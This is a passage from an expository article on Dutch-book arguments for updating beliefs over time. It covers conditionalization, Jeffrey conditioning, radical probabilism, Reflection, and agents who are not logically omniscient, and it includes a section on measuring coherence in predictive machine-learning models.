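She avoids this by conditionalizing on which door the host opened, since he will open exactly one. But the rule "conditionalize on what you learn" depends only on what she actually learned, not on what she might have learned instead. The Dutch-book argument therefore supports a narrower rule, to conditionalize when the possible pieces of evidence exclude each other and cover every case.

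An agent can also be wrong about how her evidence depends on the facts. Catonini and Lanzani, in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, show that this mistake alone cannot expose her to a sure loss, provided she never thinks a state possible after evidence that rules it out. It can still make her lose on average. They describe Larry, who takes the first bus that comes to one of three places where there may be fireworks. If he finds none at the marina, he becomes confident that they are at the square. If he finds none at the park, he favours the marina, and if he finds none at the square, he favours the park. He then accepts a bet that wins 9 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Wherever the fireworks are, he is equally likely to end up at each of the two wrong places. He wins his bet at one and loses it at the other, so on average he loses money.

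Lewis's book also fails if the agent can become certain of something false. Suppose she mishears a forecast of a dry day as a forecast of rain. The bookie refunds the conditional ticket but still buys a ticket on rain from her for 40 cents. If it stays dry, she keeps the 40 cents and finishes 30 cents ahead. A bookie can fix this by exploiting her certainty. An agent who is certain that the forecast predicted rain will give away a ticket that pays $1 if it did not, because she considers the ticket worthless. Rescorla's *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* (2022) extends Lewis's result to cases in which the evidence may be false. Pettigrew's *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false* (2020) derives Rescorla's argument as a special case of a more general one. Rescorla (2025) combined the two extensions by proving a theorem and its converse for evidence that may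 be false and may have had probability 0.

### When nobody knows where she will move

What the argument shows depends most on the assumption that the bookie knows her plan. Suppose the agent's probability may move to either 0.4 or 0.8 after a forecast of rain, and neither she nor the bookie knows which. The bookie again sells her the conditional ticket for 60 cents. If her price falls to 40 cents, he makes 20 cents by buying it back, but if it rises to 80, he loses 20 cents by doing so. If he starts by buying the ticket from her instead, he makes 20 cents by selling it back when her price rises and loses 20 cents when it falls.

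No other combination of bets on rain and the forecast can guarantee him a profit. Suppose that, over many repetitions, the forecast predicts rain half the time. After half of those forecasts of rain, she moves to 0.4 and it rains 40% of the time. After the other half, she moves to 0.8 and it rains 80% of the time. Rain then follows 60% of all the forecasts of rain. Every bet at her prices therefore breaks even on average, whether she makes it before or after the forecast, so no combination of these bets can lose in every case.

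The bookie only needs to know whether her new credence will be above or below 0.6, not its exact value. If she might move to 0.4 or 0.5, he can sell her the conditional ticket for 60 cents and, if the forecast predicts rain, buy a ticket on rain from her for at most 50 cents. He also sells her, for 5 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents if the forecast predicts rain. She then loses at least 5 cents whatever the forecast.

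In Lewis's book, the bookie's knowledge of the plan gives him no unfair advantage, because the agent knows it too. He learns from the forecast when to make the third trade and from the plan what her price will be, so he does not need to observe her later credence. Rescorla (2023) argues in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* that this book therefore still works when people can misread each other's credences and their own, whereas the parallel book for Reflection does not.

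Lewis's argument shows only that if an agent knows how she will respond to each possible piece of evidence, her responses should follow conditionalization. Vineberg credits Bas van Fraassen with observing that the bookie has no guaranteed profit unless the agent has committed in advance to a particular deviation from conditionalization. If she is not certain to follow her plan but has a definite credence that she will, the bookie can sometimes protect himself with an extra bet that he wins if she departs from it. But the argument does not require her to have such a credence. Skyrms agrees that the argument does not show that a person must have an updating rule, and the forum post *Radical Probabilism* likewise treats it as a constraint on updates that the agent can foresee.

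### Is a plan to change prices inconsistent?

Howson rejects even the conditional conclusion. Someone who believes A today and not-A tomorrow has changed her mind without ever holding inconsistent beliefs. In the same way, Howson argues, an agent can consistently consider 60 cents fair today and 40 cents fair tomorrow. The book combines prices that the agent never accepts at the same time. The foolishness of betting at both prices would lie in the betting, not in the beliefs. Howson adds that the argument would be trivial if it covered only agents whose planned credence matched their present conditional credence, since these agents already satisfy conditionalization.

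Vineberg's partial answer is that the plan is part of the agent's state of mind before the forecast, and it fixes a later conditional credence that differs from her present one. The conflict is therefore present from the start, although Vineberg thinks a violation of the probability axioms is more like a straightforward inconsistency.

The answer works best if she endorses her plan. She then holds both that rain would be 60% likely after a forecast of rain and that 40% is the right credence to adopt after exactly that forecast. If she predicts that a drug will lower her credence to 40% but does not endorse the lower credence, Howson is right that her present judgments do not conflict. The drug case raises the question of Reflection, whether she should defer to credences she expects to have.

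### Uncertain evidence and Jeffrey conditioning

People often gain evidence without becoming certain of anything they could state. Suppose the agent hears the forecast through heavy static and ends up 80% confident that it predicted rain. Conditionalization does not apply, because she has not learned for certain that it did. Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for such cases, now called Jeffrey conditioning.

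To derive it, let P′ stand for her credences after the broadcast. If they are coherent, her new credence in rain must be an average of her new conditional credences:

P′(H) = P′(H given E) × P′(E) + P′(H given not-E) × P′(not-E).

If hearing the forecast has changed her confidence in E but not how likely she thinks rain would be given E or given not-E, the old conditional credences can replace the new ones:

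P′(H) = P(H given E) × P′(E) + P(H given not-E) × P′(not-E).

This is Jeffrey's formula. Suppose her credence in rain given a forecast of a dry day is 0.2. Before the broadcast, her overall credence in rain was 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.4. Afterwards it should be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.52. If she had heard the forecast clearly and become certain of E, the formula would have given 0.6, as conditionalization does. With more than two possible forecasts, the formula has one term for each.

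The formula's only requirement beyond coherence is that the conditional credences stay fixed. In *Is There a Dutch Book Argument for Probability Kinematics?* (1980), whose title uses Jeffrey's name for the rule, Armendt constructed a Dutch book against anyone who plans to violate this requirement. Suppose she plans to lower her credence in rain given E from 0.6 to 0.4, however confident in E she becomes. Before the broadcast, the bookie sells her the conditional ticket for 60 cents. He also sells her, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays 20 cents if E is true. After the broadcast, he buys a conditional ticket from her for 40 cents. If E is true, she loses 20 cents on the conditional tickets and gains 10 on the other one. If E is false, he refunds her 60 cents and she refunds his 40, but she loses the 10 cents she paid for the ticket on E. Armendt's own version uses a ticket on E half as large,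 so she still loses either way, but the amount depends on whether E is true.

Other plans are harder to exploit. Suppose she will lower her conditional credence to 0.4 if her confidence in E ends below 0.7, but raise it to 0.8 otherwise. The bookie can't tell in advance whether to buy or sell, but he can sell her a ticket on rain that is void unless E is true and her confidence ends below 0.7. If she pays 60 cents for this ticket too, he can buy it back for 40 cents whenever it isn't void, and another bet covers the other cases.

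She will pay 60 cents only if her future confidence in E gives her no evidence about rain beyond what E gives her. Armendt finds this condition plausible for most claims. If a coin is fair, for instance, the chance of heads on the tenth toss is 1/2 whatever she comes to believe about its fairness. The condition fails for claims about her own later beliefs, or about anything correlated with them, so a plan that breaks Jeffrey's rule for those claims need not lead to a Dutch book.

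Vineberg reports that Skyrms also proved the converse for Jeffrey conditioning. Like Lewis's book, the argument applies only to a known plan. If the agent did not foresee that the broadcast would change her conditional credences, there is no book against her. Jeffrey allowed such changes. His wider view, that credences need not change by any fixed rule, is called radical probabilism.

### Refusing the first bet

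Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher objected that the agent knows her plan as well as the bookie does, so she can foresee that buying the conditional ticket for 60 cents will leave her 10 cents poorer. Since she prefers breaking even to losing 10 cents, she will refuse to trade.

Skyrms first replies that the objection does not apply to Lewis's theorem, which concerns an agent who posts her prices and honours them. He still accepts a stronger test, in which the bookie discloses his strategy and the agent decides whether to bet after considering everything that may follow. He argues that the agent does no better by refusing to bet.

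Maher's analysis assumes that the bookie leaves if she refuses his first offer, but he can return after the forecast. If it predicts rain, he will offer her 40 cents for a ticket on rain, and by then she will accept. Her present credence in rain given that forecast is 60%, so she now expects the sale to have a 60% chance of losing her 60 cents and a 40% chance of gaining her 40, for an average loss of 20 cents. Since the forecast has a 50% chance of predicting rain, refusing to trade now has an expected cost of 10 cents, the same as accepting the book.

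If the bookie bribes her with an extra cent for each trade, she prefers the certain loss. If she accepts the book, she makes two or three trades and loses 7 or 8 cents. If she refuses at first, she makes at most one trade, and her expected loss is 9.5 cents.

Levi also asked whether it would be rational for the bookie to return, since she could ignore that possibility if it weren't. Skyrms replies that if the bookie began with her credences and conditionalizes, he will value a ticket on rain at 60 cents after a forecast of rain. He therefore expects to gain 20 cents by buying it from her for 40 cents, whether or not she accepted his earlier offers.

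The reply assumes that she cannot bind herself now to refuse the later offer. If she could, she could keep her plan to adopt a credence of 0.4 and still avoid the sure loss. But guarding against her own future prices suggests that she does not fully endorse the plan, and it would be simpler to change the plan. In Skyrms's model, an agent who chooses her updating rule in advance does best by choosing conditionalization, which has an expected cost of zero.

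Skyrms agrees with Levi and Maher that rationality does not demand coherence over time whatever the consequences. For example, Ulysses expects the Sirens' song to convince him that it is safe to sail towards them. He could avoid a Dutch book by becoming certain now that sailing will be safe if he hears the song, because his change of belief would then fit conditionalization, but this would be disastrous.

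### Using the book to measure predictive models

Computer models that update their predictions as data arrive often only approximate conditionalization. In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) use a version of Lewis's book to measure how far such models deviate from it. They call a model coherent if its current prediction equals the average of its possible updated predictions, each weighted by the probability the model assigns to the data that would lead to it. This differs from obeying the probability axioms at a single time.

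The agent in the forecast example fails their test. Her credence in rain is 0.4. Suppose she plans to keep it there if the forecast predicts rain and lower it to 0.2 if it predicts a dry day. Each forecast has a probability of 0.5, so her average future credence is 0.3. A bookie sells her a $1 ticket on rain for 40 cents. He also pays her 30 cents for a contract that will pay him her price for such a ticket after the forecast. After the forecast, he uses the money from the contract to buy a ticket on rain from her at the new price. The payouts on rain cancel, and she has lost 10 cents, as in Lewis's original book.

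The test is weaker than a test for conditionalization. If the agent planned to ignore the forecast and stay at 0.4 in both cases, she would pass, because her current credence would equal her average future credence. She would still lose 10 cents to Lewis's book, because it uses her conditional credence of 0.6.

To turn the loss into a measure, Reason and colleagues require that the agent's wealth always cover the largest possible payments on the contracts she has sold. Let D be the largest difference, over all events, between an event's current predicted probability and its average updated probability. If she starts with $1 and the stake is s, the opening trades reduce her wealth to 1 − sD. The contracts she has sold can require a payment of up to s, so s can be at most 1/(1 + D). The guaranteed loss sD is therefore at most D/(1 + D), and the paper proves that no other book in this setting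 can extract more. In the forecast example, D is 0.1, and the bookie can take about 9% of her wealth. If D had its maximum value of 1, he could take half.

D is hard to estimate from few updates, so the experiments use a related quantity, the incoherence ratio. Its numerator is the squared distance from the current prediction to the average updated prediction, and its denominator is the average squared distance from the individual updated predictions to that average. The ratio is 0 for a coherent model and 1 if the systematic shift is as large as the variation due to the data.

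Reason and colleagues first measured the ratio for several kinds of model on eight datasets. Methods that condition exactly had ratios indistinguishable from zero. The median ratio was below 0.01 for a simple logistic regression but 0.90 for CatBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. Accuracy did not guarantee coherence. A version of TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables of data, was the most accurate model on seven of the eight datasets, but on all five classification datasets its ratio was at least ten times that of a less accurate method that approximates Bayesian updating.

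Further experiments tested whether incoherence affects decisions about which data to collect next. One common formula scores a possible observation by how much it should reduce uncertainty, starting from the uncertainty of the model's current prediction. Another measures the reduction from the uncertainty of the average updated prediction. The two formulas agree for a coherent model, but for eight approximate models they led to different choices in 26% to 80% of decisions. The formula based on the current prediction gave worse results on average. In a separate test with an approximate form of linear regression, it did worse than choosing data at random, while the other formula nearly matched exact conditioning.

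Models with higher incoherence ratios tended to have more distorted scores. The ratio did not predict how large a loss a disagreement between the formulas would cause, which depended mainly on the model's initial accuracy. A model that conditions exactly can still predict poorly if its assumptions are badly mistaken.

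## Future beliefs when no update rule is fixed

Lewis's book works only against an agent who knows how she will respond to her evidence, and people often don't know. Abram Demski's forum post *Radical Probabilism* illustrates the difference. Someone may have decided in advance that if little green men landed in her yard, she would believe she was hallucinating. But if she saw a convincing proof that P = NP, a mathematical claim most experts expect to be false, she might not know what to think until she had considered it carefully.

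Richard Jeffrey's radical probabilism allows unplanned changes of mind. It requires an agent's credences to be coherent at each time, but does not require her to follow any particular rule when she revises them.

### Why Jeffrey gave up the rule

Jeffrey called the opposing view dogmatic probabilism. As Demski sets it out, that view adds three assumptions to coherence:

- Only observations give an agent reason to change her credences.
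- She becomes certain of whatever she observes.
- Observing E does not change her conditional credences given E.

These assumptions lead to conditionalization. If the agent is certain of E, her new credence in H equals her new credence in H given E, which by the third assumption equals her old credence in H given E. Jeffrey conditioning drops the second assumption and keeps the third. Radical probabilism drops all three, so almost any change is permissible. One exception is that a credence of 0 must stay at 0. An agent with credence 0 in a claim would give away a ticket on it, and a bookie could take the ticket at no risk and sell it back to her if her credence ever rose.

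One of Jeffrey's reasons was that he doubted people are ever certain of their evidence. Demski presents this argument as an imaginary debate about someone who sees a cloth in dim light and becomes 80% confident that it is red. Jeffrey's opponent insists that she must be certain of something that explains the 80%, such as the light reaching her eyes. But she doesn't know the light in detail, and her retina and optic nerve process the signal and add noise before she sees anything. It is hard to find a claim she is certain of that would justify exactly 80% confidence. The real Jeffrey did dismiss the attempt to separate outer events from inner observations as "inner-outer hocus pocus".

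Another, practical reason was that people often take advice from experts without learning what the experts observed. In Demski's example, the owner of an ancient artefact gives odds of 3 to 1 that humans made it rather than aliens. A metallurgist reports that her test results are four times as likely if humans made it as if aliens did, and an anthropologist reports that its style is only half as likely if humans made it. If the two reports are independent of each other and of what the owner already knew, he can sensibly update by multiplying the odds, even though he can't describe the evidence behind the reports. This gives 3 × 4 × ½, or 6 to 1, and raises his credence in a human origin from 75% to about 86%.

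Jeffrey came to recommend this method partly because his earlier rule, Jeffrey conditioning, can give different results when the same evidence arrives in a different order. In Demski's example, two correlated claims, A and B, each start with a credence of 50%. Using Jeffrey conditioning to raise B to 60% and then A to 60% pushes B up to about 62%. In the opposite order, A ends at about 62% and B at 60%. Multiplying the odds gives the same result in either order.

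If a theory of rational belief supplied a rule for updating, an agent who knew the rule could predict her own updates, and Lewis's book would then apply to her. The Jeffrey of the debate responds to the demand for a rule by saying that advice can be useful without being a formula, and that people often cannot say why they changed their minds. Demski mentions someone who lowers her confidence because she has been overconfident in similar situations. This change is reasonable but hard to describe as conditionalizing on an observation. Huttegger (2017) has since developed a theory of learning in Jeffrey's tradition for learners who receive much less information than the standard theory assumes.

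Without an update rule, it is less clear what coherence over time could mean. Brian Skyrms gave an answer in "Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism". According to Demski, Skyrms requires that an agent's prices not expose her to a sure loss over time, and derives coherence at each time from this requirement. Skyrms also proves that, in his model, an agent defers to her own future credences.

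### Betting on a future price

Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in H and is certain that next week it will be 0.7. A bookie can buy a $1 ticket on H from her for 50 cents today and sell it back to her for 70 cents next week. *Redesigning Quantum Theory* (Weiss 2026), a dissertation on the foundations of quantum mechanics, uses this Dutch book to argue that an agent who is certain of her future credence should adopt it now. This bookie knows only what the agent knows, unlike the bookie who had an unfair advantage from foreseeing the change in the cricket odds.

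Usually, neither she nor the bookie knows what her future credence will be. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that it will be 0.9 next week and a 40% chance that it will be 0.4. Her expected future credence is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7. If the bookie buys a ticket for 50 cents today, he may have to sell it back for 40.

The bookie can remove the risk with a certificate that pays whatever her fair price for a $1 ticket on H is next week. Since she expects that price to be 70 cents on average, she will pay 70 cents for the certificate. He buys a ticket on H from her for 50 cents and sells her the certificate. Next week he pays her what the certificate is worth and sells the ticket back to her for the same amount.

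| Credence next week | Sells ticket | Buys certificate | Certificate pays | Buys ticket back | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +$0.50 | −$0.70 | +$0.90 | −$0.90 | −$0.20 |
| 0.4 | +$0.50 | −$0.70 | +$0.40 | −$0.40 | −$0.20 |

She no longer owes anything on H, so she loses 20 cents whether H is true or false. Her future credence cancels out, so the bookie doesn't need to predict it. She also can't avoid the loss by misstating that credence next week. If she names a price of a dollar, the certificate pays her a dollar, but she has to pay a dollar for the ticket. If her expected future credence were below 0.5, the bookie would reverse every trade.

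To avoid this book, the agent must keep her present credence equal to her expected future credence. Probability theorists call this the martingale property. It allows large changes in credence even when no evidence is specified. An agent with credence 0.5 may expect to move to either 0.9 or 0.1, provided she considers them equally likely. But she may not stay at 0.5 if she expects her credence to rise on average.

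Demski compares the agent to a roommate who conditionalizes perfectly on everything he sees and hears. Someone who lives with him cannot observe all his evidence, so his credences seem to her to shift without explanation. She can still judge that his credences should not drift in a direction he could have predicted. Jeffrey applied the same standard without assuming that every change comes from hidden evidence.

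Demski also states a version for evidence, without proof and with a warning that it may need extra conditions. In this version, the average credence an agent expects to have after learning E should equal her present credence given E. A bookie can enforce this with a conditional certificate. In the forecast example, the agent's credence in rain given a forecast of rain was 0.6. Suppose she now expects to move to either 0.3 or 0.7 after such a forecast, with equal probability, for an average of 0.5. The bookie sells her the conditional ticket on rain for 60 cents and pays her 50 cents for a certificate on her new price. Both payments are refunded if the forecast is for a dry day. If the forecast is for rain, she pays him her new price on the certificate, and he uses the money to buy a ticket on rain from her. She loses 10 cents, and a side bet on the forecast can spread the loss over both cases.

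Lewis's book is the special case in which the agent knows what her new price will be, so the bookie needs no certificate. The agent whose price might move to 0.4 or 0.8 is safe if she considers the two equally likely, because they average 0.6, her current price.

### Reflection

In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a stronger principle, Reflection. Let P be the agent's present credences and Pₜ her credences at some later time. Then

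P(H given Pₜ(H) = r) = r,

provided she now thinks there is some chance that her later credence will be r. On the supposition that she will be 90% confident of rain tomorrow, she should be 90% confident of it now.

Reflection implies that an agent's present credence equals her expected future credence, as Weiss shows by averaging over the credences she might come to have. But the equality does not imply Reflection. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in H and expects it to move to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, but thinks H is 50% likely whichever way it moves. Her expected future credence is 0.5, so the certificate book does not work against her, but she violates Reflection.

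Van Fraassen's book does work against her. Mahtani illustrates it with Delia, whose credence that kebabs are healthy is 0.7. Delia thinks there is a 20% chance that she will get drunk and have a credence of 0.9 by 10 p.m. Even supposing that she will, her present credence that kebabs are healthy is still 0.7. The bookie makes these trades:

1. Early in the evening, he sells her a ticket for 4 cents that pays 20 cents if her credence is 0.9 at 10 p.m.
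2. At the same time, he pays her 70 cents for a $1 ticket on the claim that kebabs are healthy, which is void unless her credence is 0.9 at 10 p.m.
3. If it is, he then sells her an ordinary $1 ticket on the same claim for 90 cents.

If her credence rises to 0.9, Delia gains 16 cents on the first trade and loses 20 cents on the other two, a net loss of 4 cents. If it does not, she loses the 4 cents she paid for the first ticket. This is Lewis's construction with "my credence will be 0.9" in place of the forecast. The bookie needs to see her credence at 10 p.m. but not to predict it.

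An agent who is certain that she will conditionalize on true evidence has good reason to satisfy Reflection. If the agent in the forecast example conditionalizes, her credence in rain will be 0.6 after a forecast of rain and 0.2 after a forecast of a dry day. Supposing that her later credence will be 0.6 is then the same as supposing that the forecast will predict rain, and her current credence in rain given that forecast is 0.6. Delia is not certain that the beliefs she will hold when she is drunk will come from conditionalizing on true evidence.

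### The drug and the disagreeing couple

Christensen described a more extreme case. A man has just taken a drug called LSQ that will convince him within an hour that he can fly. It won't give him the power to fly, and it won't affect his memory or his other judgments. Suppose his credence that he can fly is now 0.01 and he is certain that it will soon be 0.99. Reflection requires him to raise it to 0.99 immediately, and so does the weaker requirement that present credence equal expected future credence. If he sensibly refuses, a bookie can buy a ticket from him for 1 cent and sell it back an hour later for 99 cents.

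The no-advantage condition does not exclude this book, because the man knows everything the bookie knows. It does exclude the book in an example by William Talbott, which Vineberg recounts. A woman is 99% sure that she had spaghetti last night. She eats it about once every ten days, so in a year, when she has forgotten, her credence that she had it on that date will be 0.1. If she had spaghetti, the bookie profits by selling her a ticket now and buying it back in a year. But if she had something else and knows it, her credence now is close to 0, and he must buy first and sell later. Next year her price will be 10 cents in both cases, so to know whether to buy or sell then, the bookie has to remember something about her dinner that she has forgotten. Hitchcock, who proposed the no-advantage condition, accepted that it deals with forgetting but not with cases like LSQ.

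Christensen concluded that a book made at two different times does not reveal an inconsistency, and compared it to a book against two people who disagree. Suppose Delia thinks there is a 20% chance that her husband has credence 0.9 that kebabs are healthy, while her own credence, given that he does, is 0.7. The bookie makes the first two trades with Delia, using her husband's present credence in place of her later one, and sells the third ticket to her husband if his credence is 0.9. The couple loses 4 cents between them whatever he believes. They could avoid this if Delia made her credence, given that her husband's is r, equal to r. Nobody thinks that rationality requires this of married people, and Christensen saw no more reason to require a person to agree with her later self.

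The comparison casts doubt on Demski's explanation of the certificate book. Demski argues that next week the ticket and the certificate will both be worth the agent's new credence, so they should have the same price now. But this assumes that she accepts her later credence as the measure of the ticket's value then. The man who has taken LSQ expects a ticket on his flying to be as worthless in an hour as it is now, even though he will be willing to pay 99 cents for it.

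He would have a reason to value the ticket if other people were also going to pay 99 cents, since he could buy it for a cent and sell it to them at a profit. If his drugged self is the only buyer, he gains nothing by selling it, because the money is already his. Skyrms's theory, like logical induction, treats credences as market prices, and a predictable rise in a market price gives anyone a chance to profit. A single person's credences are like market prices in this respect only if he trusts his future self.

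Vineberg objects that if Christensen is right that books spread over time reveal no inconsistency, then Lewis's book reveals none either, so an agent could plan to violate conditionalization without fault. Several philosophers have therefore looked for a difference between the two books.

### Incoherence and self-doubt

Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, argues that some Dutch books reveal incoherence while others reveal only self-doubt, a less serious fault in which an agent suspects that she is or will be incoherent. As Vineberg and Mahtani present it, the argument has four premises:

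1. An agent's credences condone certain bets as fair, whether or not she ever makes them.
2. A set of bets is a Dutch book against her if it loses money in every possible world in which she has the credences that condone it.
3. A Dutch book reveals incoherence only if the same bets lose money in every possible world, including worlds in which she has different credences and would refuse them.
4. The books against violators of the probability axioms and of conditionalization meet this stricter condition, but the book against violators of Reflection does not.

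It follows that violating Reflection does not by itself make an agent incoherent. The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Delia's credences at 10 p.m. determine both which bets she accepts and which of her tickets pay, and the premise separates these two roles by holding the bets fixed while her credences vary. If she reaches 0.9, the bookie makes all three trades. The same trades would leave her 6 cents ahead in a world where her credence at 10 p.m. is still 0.7 and kebabs are healthy. She would lose 4 cents on the first ticket, the second would be void, and she would gain 10 cents on the third. The whale agent's tickets, by contrast, lose 10 cents in every world, whatever she believes there.

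This distinction does not depend on whether the bets are spread over time. Charlotte's uncertainty about her own present credence also counts as self-doubt. Mahtani gives another single-time example, in which an agent wonders about the claim C that there is some claim in which her credence is exactly 0.5. If her credence in C is 0.5, then C is true, so on the supposition that her credence in C is 0.5, she should be certain of C. A rule telling her to defer to her own present credences would instead require her credence in C to be 0.5 on that supposition.

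The fourth premise is harder to defend. Mahtani points out that Lewis's book also fails the stricter condition if "possible world" has its ordinary meaning. In the forecast example, the bookie makes the third trade only after a forecast of rain. But if we hold all three trades fixed, the agent ends 30 cents ahead in a world where the forecast was for a dry day and it stays dry, just as she did when she misheard the forecast. Briggs avoids this result by counting only worlds in which the agent's new evidence is true. After a forecast of rain, the world with the dry forecast no longer counts, and the agent loses money in all the others.

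In *Diachronic Dutch Books* (2012), Mahtani argued that this makes the standard for coherence unreasonably strict, because some cases of self-doubt then count as incoherence. The definition suggests how that could happen. If part of what Delia learns at 10 p.m. is that her credence is now 0.9, only worlds in which it is 0.9 count, and her bets lose money in all of them. So noticing her own confidence would apparently make her incoherent rather than merely self-doubting.

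Mahtani agrees with Briggs that Delia is not incoherent, but argues for this by varying what the words mean. The bookie can see the number 0.9 in Delia's credence spreadsheet at 10 p.m., so he knows when to make the third trade. He does not know whether the sentence "Delia's credence at 10 p.m. is 0.9" is true, since for all he knows "credence" means half-credence. If it means that, her first ticket pays nothing, the second is void, and she gains 6 cents overall if the sentence "kebabs are healthy" is true. Varying the meanings does not show that someone who plans to violate conditionalization is coherent. Her bets are about rain and the forecast, and whatever "the forecast predicts rain" means, she learns that sentence when it is true. Lewis's book therefore guarantees her a loss under every interpretation if the bookie may know her plan, but Mahtani leaves open whether he may. The verdict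 on Delia depends on treating "credence" as a word whose meaning can vary, which Pust disputes.

Reflection concerns an agent's credences at one time, but the Dutch book against an agent who violates it uses her credences at two times. Pettigrew therefore holds that the book's real target is her updating rule, since an agent who violates Reflection cannot be following conditionalization. Vineberg replies that a bookie can exploit such an agent whether or not she has adopted a rule. This reply matters for radical probabilists, who may not have an updating rule.

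Huttegger's *In Defense of Reflection* accepts the Dutch-book argument for Reflection on what he calls an undogmatic reading, and adds an argument from the aim of making one's credences as accurate as possible. As Vineberg describes his view, Reflection is an ideal of consistency, and falling short of it may be most rational in bad circumstances. This fits the LSQ case well. The man's credences over the next hour are a poor guide to action, and the book correctly shows that something is wrong with them. But the drug causes the problem, and he would make it worse by adopting the mistaken belief early.

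### Trusting only some future beliefs

Briggs also restricts Reflection itself. Under Qualified Reflection, an agent should obey Reflection only if she is certain that she will conditionalize on true evidence. Agents who are nearly certain of this should come close to obeying Reflection, according to a related principle called Distorted Reflection. The man who has taken LSQ knows that he will not conditionalize, so Qualified Reflection does not require him to defer to his later belief.

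Qualified Reflection is little help to a radical probabilist, who thinks that a person can change her mind rationally without conditionalizing. If she expects to reconsider a difficult proof over the next week, it does not tell her to defer to the result. Demski proposes a restriction that does cover this case, under which she defers to her future beliefs only if they come from a "virtuous epistemic process", a way of reasoning that she endorses. She can then trust what she will conclude after a week of careful thought without trusting what a psychedelic pill would make her believe.

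The same restriction applies to the married couple. If Delia endorses her husband's way of forming beliefs about food, she should defer to him. But Demski allows that two people can both be perfectly rational without trusting each other at all. Delia's drunken self is then like a husband whose judgment she does not trust.

We can apply the restriction to the certificate book by making all the bets void if anything disrupts the agent's reasoning before the later trade. The man who takes LSQ then loses nothing, because the drug cancels every bet. Suppose instead that an agent with credence 0.5 in H plans to spend the week studying the question. She endorses this process and expects it to leave her with an average credence of 0.7. The bets on her future credence stand, and she loses 20 cents. She can't object that she distrusts her future opinion, because she endorses the process that will produce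 it. The restricted book therefore still constrains an agent who endorses a process: she must not expect it to raise or lower her credences on average.

However, the restricted principle does not specify which processes deserve endorsement. The man rejects LSQ only because he knows that it causes false beliefs about flying, and calling the drug a disruption just restates that judgment. A cult member who sincerely regarded LSQ as a source of insight could satisfy the restricted principle by becoming confident now that he can fly. If endorsing a process just means being willing to defer to its results, the principle requires agents to defer to whatever they already defer to. Briggs's requirement of conditionalizing on true evidence gives an independent reason to distrust the drug, though it also excludes much ordinary thinking.

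Demski acknowledges part of this difficulty. People generally expect to reach better conclusions by thinking longer, but they have no exact description of their own thinking and cannot always tell whether a change continues or disrupts it. This also creates a practical problem for the bookie, because someone has to decide whether the bets are void. The decision is easier when the process is an explicit calculation. A person about to run a reliable program to check whether a large number is prime can say exactly which process she trusts, even though she cannot predict its answer.

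## Agents who do not know all of logic

Suppose an agent who has never computed the 87,653rd digit of pi will buy or sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if that digit is odd. A bookie who has computed the digit can win 50 cents from her with a single bet. If the digit is odd, he buys the ticket from her and collects a dollar. If it is even, he sells her the ticket and pays nothing.

His advantage differs from that of the bookie who peeked at the card, though the two seem the same. The card could have been red, so no single bet on it would have lost her money in every possibility. But the digit could not have been different, so one of the two bets on it loses in every logically possible situation and is a Dutch book under the classical definition. To avoid it, she must be certain of the right answer. The same is true of every other claim that logic or mathematics settles, so coherence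 requires logical omniscience, which is certainty of every logical truth.

This is not a valid book by the standard of actual belief. Whether it is valid by the could-have-known standard depends on her equipment. She could find the digit in a moment with a laptop, but probably not in a lifetime by hand.

The statistician Leonard Savage made a similar complaint using a remote digit of pi, and Ian Hacking took it up in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967). Someone who had to bet on the digit would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The statistician I. J. Good wrote of "evolving" probabilities, which change as a person thinks, without any new observation. The classical theory doesn't allow for these changes because it assumes a logically omniscient agent, who would learn nothing by thinking.

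### Possibilities the agent has not ruled out

Hacking's solution was to change which situations count as possible. The Dutch book theorem works only if every situation counted is logically possible. For example, a bookie who pays 90 cents for a ticket on a tautology is not sure of a profit if we also count a situation in which the tautology is false. The converse theorem requires counting every logically possible situation, so the standard argument uses exactly the logically possible ones.

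Hacking replaced logical possibility with personal possibility. A sentence is personally possible for an agent if she does not know that it is false. She must be certain of a sentence only if she knows it is true, and her credence that one or the other of two sentences is true must equal the sum of her credences in each only if she knows they cannot both be true. Both answers about the digit of pi are personally possible for her, so she may price the ticket at 50 cents. The bookie is not allowed to know more than she does about logic or the world, which excludes a bookie who has computed the digit.

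The proposal depends on a strict sense of "know". Eells explains in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990) that, on Hacking's view, someone can know p and "if p then q", and know how to draw the inference, yet not know q because she has never put the two together. Otherwise, anyone who knew the axioms of arithmetic would count as knowing every theorem.

Richard Pettigrew has developed Hacking's idea using a general theorem of de Finetti's. Whichever possibilities we count, an agent avoids a Dutch book exactly when her credences are a weighted average of the truth values in those possibilities, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The theorem lets us track a Dutch book as the agent learns more logic.

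Schwarz's agent had credences of 0.4 in A, 0.2 in B and 0.5 in "A or B", which we can call C. Suppose she has not yet noticed how the three sentences are related. As before, the bookie sells her tickets on A and B and buys one on C from her.

| A | B | C | Her net result | What rules this out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | +$0.90 | Learning that A and B exclude each other |
| True | True | False | +$1.90 | Learning that C means "A or B" |
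| True | False | True | −$0.10 | |
| True | False | False | +$0.90 | Learning that C means "A or B" |
| False | True | True | −$0.10 | |
| False | True | False | +$0.90 | Learning that C means "A or B" |
| False | False | True | −$1.10 | Learning that C means "A or B" |
| False | False | False | −$0.10 | |

While all eight possibilities are open, no credences in the three sentences can expose her to a Dutch book. Once she notices that C means "A or B", four possibilities remain. Her credence in C must now be at least as high as her credences in A and in B, and no higher than their sum. Her credence of 0.5 meets this requirement, and the bets still do not make a book, because she would gain 90 cents if A and B were both true. Once she learns that A and B cannot both be true, she loses 10 cents in every remaining possibility, so the same bets at the same prices are now a valid book.

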